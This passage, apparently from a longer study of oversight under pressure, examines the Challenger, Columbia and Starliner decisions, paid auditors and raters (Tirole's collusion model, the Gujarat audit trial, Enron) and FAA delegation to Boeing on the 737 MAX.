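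Vaughan's theory explains the years of approvals better than it explains the last evening. By then, engineers who had helped to normalise the damage were saying that cold made this flight different, and Lund could not remember Marshall ever before asking Thiokol to prove that it was *not* ready. In their private discussion, Thiokol's managers found one new argument, which was that a ring with a large piece cut out had still sealed in tests. This did not persuade the engineers who knew the joint best. Still, normalisation had probably made the pressure more effective, because a manager looking for a reason to launch could point to 24 successful flights.

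### Columbia and the requests for images

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing, and hot gas entered through the damage during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

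The space station was late and over budget, and NASA had promised to launch a connecting module called Node 2 by 19 February 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this deadline an artificial requirement that created intense schedule pressure. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to it.

Foam had hit the shuttle on many flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank struck one of the boosters on another shuttle. Managers chose not to class the strike as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would normally have required them to solve the problem before the next flight. They also let the deadline for studying it move to after Columbia's launch. The Board found that schedule pressure had led managers to accept more and more parts that performed below specification, because earlier flights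 had succeeded with the same faults.

Engineers noticed the foam strike in launch film the day after lift-off. No camera had a clear view of the damage, so they wanted the military to photograph Columbia's wing in orbit. Staff requested images three times through different routes, none of them official. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked who had a formal requirement for the images and did not find anyone. On 22 January she ended the effort to get them. She had not consulted the engineers analysing the debris strike, and they took the cancellation as a refusal.

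One of that team's leaders, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the decision wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his managers.

The Board recognised the same reversal of the burden of proof as in 1986. Engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe, but they could not get the photographs they needed to prove it without proving it first. They then estimated the damage with a computer model that was not designed for such a large piece of foam. Their presentation included serious uncertainties, but the Mission Management Team heard a short summary that there was no danger to the flight.

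An unfavourable finding would have caused clear problems for Ham. She was due to help manage the next shuttle launch, and if the foam turned out to be dangerous, NASA's rules would delay that flight and perhaps Node 2 as well. In an email during the mission, she described the earlier justification for flying with foam loss as "lousy". The Board thought her attention was already shifting from Columbia to the effect on later flights.

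The Board did not establish that she refused the images because of the deadline. She also believed that foam was too light to do serious harm, which past flights had encouraged her to think, and said that the crew could not do much about damage anyway. The Board later disputed this second point, judging that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but possible if NASA had discovered the hole early enough. Vaughan, who testified to the Board, had described the same kind of sincere but mistaken confidence at Marshall.

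#### A safety office funded by the programme

Safety staff attended the meetings this time, but they contributed little. A safety manager at NASA headquarters heard about the foam and asked colleagues about images. They told him the strike was within previous experience, and he and the head of safety left the decision to the shuttle managers.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle's safety offices depended largely on the shuttle programme for their money. They also lacked the staff to do their own detailed analyses, so they relied on the programme for much of their evidence. Although the offices were a separate layer on the organisation chart, the people with the deadline controlled the budget of those who were meant to question it. The Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, very different from the one the Rogers Commission criticised seventeen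 years earlier. It contrasted the shuttle's arrangement with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, where the people with the deadline did not control the safety budget.

The Board recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding, which would be responsible for the technical requirements and any waivers to them. NASA later set up technical authorities for engineering and safety with a reporting line outside its programmes. They had an important role in the Starliner case.

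### Starliner and the wish for two providers

After the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA paid two companies to carry astronauts to the space station, so that it would still have one working spacecraft if the other was grounded. SpaceX's Crew Dragon first flew with a crew in 2020. Boeing's Starliner had thruster failures and other problems on both of its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022.

Starliner launched with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on 5 June 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward to dock. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. After three months of argument and testing, NASA brought the capsule back empty in September, and the astronauts returned in a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

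NASA released its investigation on 19 February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* lists the three root causes that the investigators identified:

- NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the contract, so it knew too little about the capsule to judge whether it was ready.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and the thrusters operated outside the range for which the company had qualified them.
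- NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which managed the contract, had a culture that sought two successful providers and accepted more risk to get them.

Only the last of these is mainly about pressure. A NASA reviewer under no pressure could still have approved the capsule because they knew too little about it.

The investigators based their organisational findings on 66 interviews with people ranging from senior managers to line engineers. Many witnesses believed that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. The programme therefore had an interest in the same outcome as the contractor it was supposed to check. NASA acknowledged that the wish for two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and immediately after the mission.

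The schedule added to this pressure. In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch. According to SpaceQ (2026), the investigators found that being so close to launch for so long limited risk-reduction work and exhausted the staff. If launch is always a few months away, anyone who proposes an eight-month test appears to be delaying it, even though the repeated postponements would have left plenty of time for the test.

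Before Starliner's first uncrewed flight in 2019, tests had suggested that its thrusters might exceed their qualified temperature limits. NASA nevertheless accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem, and the investigators thought it had mischaracterised how serious the problem was. According to Aerospace America, Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said that inquiries into the earlier flights had often stopped before finding the underlying cause or had accepted a fault as unexplained. This looks rather like the normalisation of O-ring damage, although Starliner had flown only twice before carrying a crew.

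In a separate inquiry, NASA's inspector general reached similar conclusions, blaming overconfidence, unrealistic schedules and the agency's poor knowledge of the capsule, according to Lenta.ru's *Отчет о Starliner указал на проблемы Boeing* (2026). Opinions differ more on the remedy. The blog Behind the Black accepts that Boeing performed badly but argues that closer NASA supervision is a failed idea that would punish good contractors along with the bad one.

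### The argument over Starliner's return

While Starliner was docked, some staff felt that NASA had to prove the capsule was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to prove it was safe. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, similarly said that NASA could either work towards proving Starliner was safe for the crew or plan to use another spacecraft until someone showed that the failures would not happen again.

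Leaders at Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program kept signalling that they were ready to bring the crew home in the Starliner capsule. Interviewees remembered people shouting in meetings. In Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026), one interviewee recalls that leaders filtered out or dismissed input that did not match the outcome they wanted, and another had stopped speaking up for that reason. These are memories from a bitter dispute, and the quotations do not show how many people shared these views. But the investigators also found that NASA organisations outside the programme felt undervalued or ignored.

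The safety panel thought NASA had made all this worse by never declaring the thruster failures a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" while the capsule was in orbit. According to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, a declaration would have passed responsibility for the investigation to NASA's safety office. The panel found that without one, staff were confused for too long about who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide. NASA was familiar with the procedure because it had declared a close call after the uncrewed flight in 2019.

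The missing mishap declaration for Starliner had much the same effect as Marshall's decision not to log O-ring erosion as an anomaly. In each case, the classification would have automatically brought in another layer of review, so nobody would have had to take a complaint over a manager's head. Wattles (2026), in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*, reported that even after the flight, NASA at first let the Commercial Crew Program investigate itself. The panel has now recommended that NASA's rules require a timely declaration after any anomaly that affects crew or spacecraft safety.

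Isaacman classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, the same category as Challenger and Columbia. He cautioned that the classification reflected the cost and what could have happened, and that he was not equating the flight with the shuttle disasters (*NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, 2026).

### Why the capsule came back without its crew

The most important difference between Starliner and the Challenger and Columbia cases is that enough NASA reviewers outside the Commercial Crew Program kept objecting. The investigation, as excerpted in Roberto's *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026), identifies them as the space station programme, the flight operations directorate and the technical authorities. Their objections had little effect at first, and it took a "governance intervention" by more senior officials to ensure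 more data analysis before the final decision.

The technical authorities and the station programme had less to lose if Starliner returned empty. The technical authorities did not depend on its success, and the station programme had its own reasons to worry about a capsule with faulty thrusters near the station. Both also took part in the decision and could withhold their agreement, whereas Boisjoly could only advise managers who then decided without him. The argument therefore had to go to someone above the programme.

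They also had time. Thiokol's engineers had one evening to make their case, but Starliner could remain docked for weeks while engineers fired its thrusters in orbit and tested others on the ground. Another spacecraft could bring the crew home, which made it much easier to say no. NASA's policy of having two providers had encouraged it to accept too much risk with Starliner, but had also paid for the Crew Dragon that solved the problem. Some interviewees suspected that managers with a shuttle background still saw accepting the risk as the only real option, as it often had been when a shuttle had nowhere else to go.

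The safety panel observed the meetings and later commended NASA for putting the crew first, as The Spokesman-Review reported. The panel could not stop the return, but the presence of outside observers may have made concerns harder to dismiss.

Boeing disagreed with the decision and said the astronauts could have returned safely in the capsule, according to Michigan Public (2024). Starliner landed safely, but a thruster on the crew module failed during the descent, leaving only one working thruster for that direction of control. The investigators concluded that if that one had also failed with astronauts aboard, they would have died. This shows that the people who objected were right about how small the safety margin was, though it does not prove that a crewed return would have ended badly.

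It is harder to say which of these advantages made the difference. Crew Dragon was already flying regularly in June 2024, and the technical authorities already existed, yet NASA still approved the launch. The evidence had changed by August. Before the launch, a reviewer who objected had only test data and two uncrewed flights to cite against a programme that had been delayed for years. Afterwards, everyone knew that five thrusters had failed with two people on board.

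## Reviewers paid by the organisation they review

The shuttle programme controlled much of the money for the NASA offices that checked its safety. Outside reviewers often depend on the organisations they review for money too. A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, and decides each year whether to rehire it. Part of the auditor's income therefore depends on the company it is judging, even though its separate employer and possible legal duties to investors make its formal independence look strong. The banks that failed in 2023 had auditors on these terms, and some AI developers pay the organisations that test their models.

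### How a fee can bias a review without a bribe

Suppose the battery company needs a certificate from an outside laboratory, and the law lets it choose any of five. It has heard that one of them is strict about overheating, so it picks another. That laboratory gets an ambiguous result and has to decide whether to spend a week repeating the test. Its staff know, even if nobody mentions it, that the company will probably send next year's models too if the battery passes, and can go elsewhere next time without giving a reason if it fails.

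Over several years, the strict laboratory loses customers and the lenient ones grow, so the average review gets weaker even if no individual reviewer becomes more lenient. Price competition makes this worse, because a laboratory that expects to approve the battery anyway can skip some of the tests and charge less.

A company that pays its auditor, law firm and credit-rating agency gives all three the same reason to keep it happy. This pressure affects them all even if they never speak to one another.

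### Tirole's model of a supervisor who hides a fault

In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole published a model of when a supervisor gains by hiding what it finds. The working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes three parties. An agent does the work, and a principal wants it done well but cannot see how well the agent is doing it. A supervisor sees more than the principal does and reports to the principal. One of Tirole's examples of a supervisor is an auditor who examines a company that another firm is taking over.

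In his main illustration, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the parts arrived, so a production engineer inspects a sample and tells the owner how many faults there were. If the owner can observe every payment, a fixed wage is enough to get honest reports, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. The owner can then encourage careful work by paying the worker less when the engineer reports more faults.

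This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Let G be what the agent gains from a favourable report. Let L be what the supervisor loses by giving one falsely, including any reward the principal offers for finding faults and the expected cost of punishment. In simplified form, the supervisor can gain by hiding a fault when

G > L

Any side payment between L and G then leaves both better off. For example, if the worker gets a bonus of 100 for a clean report (G) and the engineer gets 60 for reporting a fault (L), a secret payment of 80 leaves each 20 better off than an honest report would. With a fixed wage and no risk of punishment, L is zero, so even a small gain to the worker leaves room for such a payment. Tirole showed that the supervisor is not worth hiring if the owner can observe nothing except delivery.

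The condition implies that the more a company gains from a favourable report, the larger the reward or penalty the principal needs to keep the supervisor honest. A laboratory that can delay a billion-dollar product is therefore harder to keep honest than one that certifies a low-value product, unless the penalties for a false report are also higher.

Tirole expected most hidden rewards to take forms other than money. When the client pays the reviewer, the reward can be an ordinary, public contract, and only its link to last year's favourable report is hidden and hard to prove. He also argued that long relationships make hidden deals easier to enforce, which might explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

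In his model, however, the principal loses nothing if the final result has a measurable money value and a supervisor who is indifferent to risk bears all the gains and losses. A laboratory that had to pay for every battery fire would come close to this, but few could afford it.

A supervisor can also choose not to look for problems. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to cases where the agent rewards the supervisor for not monitoring. This arrangement is probably harder to expose than a suppressed finding, because the supervisor's files contain nothing incriminating.

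### The trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid reviewers comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. The scheme's formal safeguards barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

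In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Usual rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned one at random |
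| Payment | The plant paid, on average about 24,000 rupees | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees according to accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | About 29 percent | About 5 percent |

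Auditors usually charged well below the cost of a proper audit, which was roughly 40,000 rupees for a typical textile plant. Duflo and colleagues inferred that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. Bac and Kucuksenel modelled a similar situation, in which a supervisor does not check.

Engineers re-measured pollution at plants in both groups near the end of the second year to find out how often auditors misreported. The results under the usual rule were clearest for particles in boiler smoke. Auditors reported 93 percent of plants as within the limit, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, in a band that contained only 19 percent of the engineers' readings. An auditor who invents a number has a reason to choose one in that band, because it shows compliance without looking suspiciously low.

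Across all pollutants, the new rule cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. The reduction was 19 points after adjusting for plants that did not submit an audit. Some audit firms worked under both rules at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rule, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention earlier work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial. In Gujarat, at least, much of the bias disappeared when the incentives changed.

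Plants under the changed rule also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties help explain this. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the usual rule, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

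The results allow a rough estimate of the miss rates in the pressure formula. Under the usual rule, about 44 percent of readings were actually above the limit, and the auditors passed roughly 65 percent of those. Under the changed rule, they passed about 14 percent of the readings above the limit. These estimates assume that auditors rarely reported a clean plant as dirty. They are close to the invented miss rates of 60 and 10 percent in the battery example. But the changed rule both removed the pressure and added re-checks and a bonus for accuracy, so an auditor who faced neither pressure nor checks might miss more than 14 percent.

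Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they could not measure what each one contributed. They doubted some would work alone. For example, if a central pool paid the fee but plants still chose their auditors, the plants could keep choosing lenient ones. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. The trial lasted only two years, and they warned that the engineers doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

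False audits had also weakened the next layer of oversight. The regulator believed the reports were too unreliable to use for enforcement, so its own review of them had become mostly a formality.

### When the bond issuer pays for the rating

Credit ratings provide a second test. A company that borrows money by selling bonds gets an agency to judge how likely it is to repay. Standard and Poor's (S&P) used to charge investors for its ratings, but in 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch in 1970, according to Jiang, Stanford and Xie's summary of their research (2011).

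*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. An improvement in the borrowers' finances would not explain this, because it should have affected both agencies' ratings. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater.

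The S&P evidence does not come from a randomised trial, and a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default relative to agencies paid by investors. If so, S&P's earlier ratings may have been too pessimistic. The two findings could both be true if the new income paid for better analysis overall but also made S&P more generous to valuable clients. A bond's true risk of default cannot be measured directly, so this question is harder to settle than the one in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the pollution.

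Two 2011 studies cited by Duflo and colleagues provide more evidence that business interests affect ratings. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings of complex mortgage-type securities was more accurate than the team closer to the business side. Strobl and Xia found that the gap between the ratings of an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one was wider when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

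Charging investors instead of the rated companies would not remove the conflict of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises preliminary evidence that people who rate companies for an investor tend to favour that investor's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably scrutinise the rating.

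### Enron's paid reviewers

The collapse of Enron, a Texas energy company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, involved several kinds of reviewer at once, while the Gujarat and bond market cases each show what payment can do to one kind. According to The Independent, Enron at its height had between $15 billion and $20 billion tied up in complex transactions that kept debt off its books and enriched dozens of its top executives.

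Arthur Andersen audited Enron's accounts and also sold it consulting services. In August 2001, an Enron vice president, Sherron Watkins, warned about the company's accounting. Enron asked its main outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, to look into it, although the firm had advised on some of the transactions in question. The firm saw no need for a wider investigation. Many of the stock analysts who recommended Enron's shares worked for banks that wanted its business. The rating agencies, which charged the companies they rated, kept Enron's debt at investment grade until four days before the bankruptcy.

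Enron's directors were supposed to oversee the executives, and they knew more than the analysts did. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*, a July 2002 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the board had failed in its duty to shareholders and had allowed high-risk accounting and inappropriate conflicts of interest. The Independent quoted its conclusion that "much that was wrong with Enron was known to the board". The subcommittee also criticised $750 million in bonuses for 2000, when Enron reported net income of $975 million. A lawyer for the board called the findings "very unfair", according to Time's *Enron's Board Games*.

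A second Senate inquiry covered the watchdogs outside Enron. Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' report, *Financial Oversight of Enron*, in October 2002. He described a "systemic and catastrophic failure" by the stock analysts, the rating agencies and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. In the committee's press release, he added that virtually nobody in the "multi-layered" system for protecting investors had seen the disaster coming or acted to prevent it.

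Enron did not pay the SEC, but the SEC had left the search for fraud largely to private auditors and boards of directors, some of whom had conflicts of interest, according to remarks by Lieberman that CNN Money (2002) reported. NASA's senior managers before the Challenger launch and Gujarat's regulator also relied on layers that were under pressure, though Gujarat's regulator knew the reports were bad.

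Payment does not explain the whole failure. Analysts and rating agencies relied on Enron's misleading published accounts, so an analyst with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake. Many companies also paid their auditors and lawyers on similar terms without collapsing. If the subcommittee was right about what the directors knew, the board's failure is stronger evidence that missing information was not the only problem.

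### When reputation disciplines a reviewer

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, calls auditors, analysts, rating agencies and securities lawyers "gatekeepers". They vouch for a company to investors who cannot check it themselves. He argues that investors can normally trust a gatekeeper because it has built its reputation over many years and with many clients, and should not be willing to risk it for one client. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* makes the same argument about rating agencies, saying that no single fee is worth losing investors' confidence. However, it also notes evidence that who pays still affects the ratings.

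The risk of losing other clients can give an audit firm a reason to report a client's faults. Suppose a firm has 200 equally valuable clients. It will lose one of them if it reports a fault, and all 200 if it hides the fault and someone finds out. Hiding the fault then loses more clients on average than reporting it whenever the chance of exposure is above 1 in 200.

An individual partner whose whole income comes from one client, however, gains the full benefit of keeping that client but bears only a small part of the damage to the firm's reputation. Exposure may also be unlikely, or come only after the people responsible have retired. And if every rating agency has given the same bond a high rating, none looks worse than its rivals when the borrower defaults, so investors have no better agency to turn to.

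Reputation can even make reviews worse when the client chooses the reviewer and nobody else cares much about the result. In Gujarat, plants wanted a cheap report showing compliance, so an auditor could win business by being known as lenient. However, in a related study, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, perhaps because some plants wanted a report the regulator would believe. They also thought that reputation should work better where a few large firms dominate, but concluded from recent US experience that it was not enough without a regulator.

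Coffee argued that concern for reputation restrained gatekeepers somewhat less by the time of Enron. During the 1990s, changes in US law made it harder to sue gatekeepers, while auditors earned more from selling consulting to the companies they audited. In terms of Tirole's condition, the expected penalty for a false report fell just as clients could offer a larger reward for one. Coffee also suggested that investors in a booming stock market paid little attention to gatekeepers, so a good reputation was worth less.

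A jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm lost most of its clients and stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. Its collapse may have made other auditors more careful, but it came too late to protect Enron's shareholders.

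## Regulators who depend on the industry they regulate

A company cannot pressure a government regulator in the way it can pressure an auditor, because it does not choose the regulator, decide whether to rehire it, or have the option of switching to a more lenient one. Many regulators also have the legal power to stop a product. But a regulator may still need the company's knowledge, its staff or its success, and these needs can put the regulator under pressure from the company's deadline too.

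### How a regulator comes to share the firm's pressure

Suppose a battery regulator has three engineers and the company it regulates has three hundred. Only the company's engineers know how the new cells behave when they get hot. The regulator could spend two years finding out for itself, but it asks the company instead, and from then on it relies on what the company's staff choose to mention. NASA was in much the same position with Starliner, because it knew too little about the capsule to judge Boeing's work.

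The regulator may then authorise twenty of the company's engineers to check the design on the government's behalf, an arrangement called delegated oversight. These engineers know the battery far better than any official does, but the company still pays them and decides on their promotions.

Regulators can also be judged by how well the industry does. Politicians notice a delayed factory sooner than a fire the regulator prevented. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it until Congress removed promotion from its mission in 1996. Finally, people move between the regulator and the industry. Officials who hope to work for the industry have a reason not to antagonize it, and those hired from the industry bring useful knowledge but also the industry's assumptions about which risks are normal.

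Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator repeatedly serves the interests of the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971 by arguing that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. The legal scholar James Kwak later described a milder form, cultural capture, in which officials adopt the industry's view because they respect its experts and deal with them every day.

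Capture differs from corruption, which involves an improper exchange such as a bribe for a permit. A captured official may take nothing, break no law and sincerely believe the product is safe. Police can search for secret payments, but there is no such evidence to find when an official trusts the only people who understand the product.

It is also easy to accuse a regulator of capture unfairly, since a regulator that agrees with a company may simply have seen good evidence. Capture is a more convincing explanation when the regulator's managers keep overruling their own experts in the company's favour without a technical reason.

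### Boeing staff who acted for the FAA

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of how the aircraft won approval. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, an international team of aviation regulators had already reached similar conclusions about delegation in 2019.

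The FAA has let industry staff do part of its certification work for more than fifty years. Under the older system, a designated engineer at a manufacturer dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005 the agency created a programme that let companies appoint and manage their own designees. Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorised representatives, who dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers. One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and he thought that check had gone.

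The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff, according to the international team. Only 24 were engineers, about one for every 60 representatives, and six of those engineers were senior. The team also noted that some of the technical staff were new and had little experience judging whether an aircraft is fit to fly.

Delegation was meant for routine, low-risk designs, so that the FAA could concentrate on new and dangerous ones. On the 737 MAX, the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

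### The price of a training requirement

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's new fuel-efficient A320neo. It updated a 1960s design, partly so that 737 pilots could switch to the new version without expensive simulator training. The committee's leaders, DeFazio and Larsen, told colleagues that Boeing was marketing the MAX to airlines in 2014 as needing no simulator training, years before the FAA had decided whether to require it.

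In December 2011 Boeing agreed to cut the price of each 737 MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this contract alone. The House Transportation Committee found that avoiding simulator training became a design objective. In 2013 Boeing managers rejected an additional airspeed indicator partly because it might have triggered the training requirement.

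The same objective affected how Boeing treated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. MCAS was software that compensated by pushing the nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up, as happened on both flights that crashed.

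People at Boeing found most of the problem years earlier. The table lists what they learned and how much of it the committee could establish had reached the FAA.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that anyone told it, though at least four authorised representatives knew |
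| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a representative agreed | No evidence that the representative passed on the reason |
| December 2015 | A representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could affect MCAS | Nothing about the concern |
| March 2016 | Senior managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS | FAA test pilots knew, but the offices responsible for pilot training and for supervising Boeing did not |
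| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings | Nothing about the concerns |

FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will respond to such a fault within four seconds. Boeing recorded the 10-second result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and told the committee that it had no duty to share them.

The minutes of the June 2013 meeting are the clearest evidence of motive. Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing's lawyer later argued that staff had only agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that he had left out the rest of the record, in which staff agreed to use the name internally and a different description externally.

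Within hours of the March 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that the system had just become more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

Commercial pressure explains some rows of the table better than others. In 2016 Boeing staff reviewed the representative's concern about repeated activation, decided that repeated activation broke no real requirement, and made only minor adjustments. They may have sincerely thought that pilots would cope. The chief project engineer told investigators that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, could activate repeatedly or had produced the 10-second result. The FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign and did not tell their colleagues, which looks more like poor communication than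 fear of Boeing.

Still, the representatives asked the right questions. They knew the design well enough to see weak points that an official with two days and a summary might have missed. But Boeing's procedures made it hard for them to contact the FAA freely, and no rule required them to report a doubt. As in the Challenger case, nobody had described the danger to the last reviewers, so they could hardly object to it.

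### What the pressure surveys measured

In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives about undue pressure. More than 520 replied. The House Transportation Committee, which got the results from a whistleblower, reported that 39 percent had perceived undue pressure, and that 80 percent of those had experienced it more than once. About 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and confusion from working both as a Boeing expert and on behalf of the government.

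Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out that 97 percent understood how to report undue pressure. That figure is less reassuring if more than a quarter were afraid to report it.

The 39 percent counts people who had felt pressure at some point, so it does not estimate q, the chance that pressure is present in a given decision. The survey also did not measure whether anyone had approved something unsafe as a result. Perhaps a third of the representatives replied, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to do so. But the survey is rare evidence of how people in a delegated layer experienced their position before an accident, when nobody was looking for someone to blame.

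A later survey found similar worries inside the FAA. Between October 2019 and February 2020, a contractor surveyed all 7,147 staff in the agency's aviation safety organisation, and a quarter replied. In the aircraft certification service, 56 percent thought that outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Others complained that companies went up the chain of command until they got the answer they wanted. However, 71 percent thought their immediate manager supported safety.

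The committee also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, including disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787 Dreamliner's lightning protection. These cases are closer to regulatory capture than the missing information about MCAS, because the FAA's experts had seen the problems and objected.

Industry also helped design the delegation system. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with companies on improving certification. The agency set up a committee co-chaired by senior FAA manager Ali Bahrami and a Boeing employee who advised on the company's delegated work. The FAA drew on the committee's recommendations when it expanded delegation. Bahrami left in 2013 for the industry's main trade association and returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of aviation safety. None of this was illegal, and someone with his experience may well have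 been the best-qualified candidate, but it shows how few people were wholly outside the industry.

### The door plug and delegation since the crashes

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, with 177 people on board. Eight suffered minor injuries, according to CBS News. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Boeing workers had removed it during a repair and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it in place.

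The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, reported in June 2025 that none of the workers who specialised in door plugs was on duty when someone closed the one that later blew out. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* explained that nobody had completed the required record of the work, so no quality inspector knew to check it. An inspection that depends on paperwork from the people being inspected can fail even when no inspector is lenient.

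Investigators mainly blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight. They also criticised the FAA, whose inspections and audit planning had not caught Boeing's repeated record-keeping and manufacturing failures, according to FLYING's *NTSB Determines Probable Cause of Door Plug Accident*. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called the FAA "the absolute last barrier of defense" and asked where it had been, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing led to Alaska Airlines door*.

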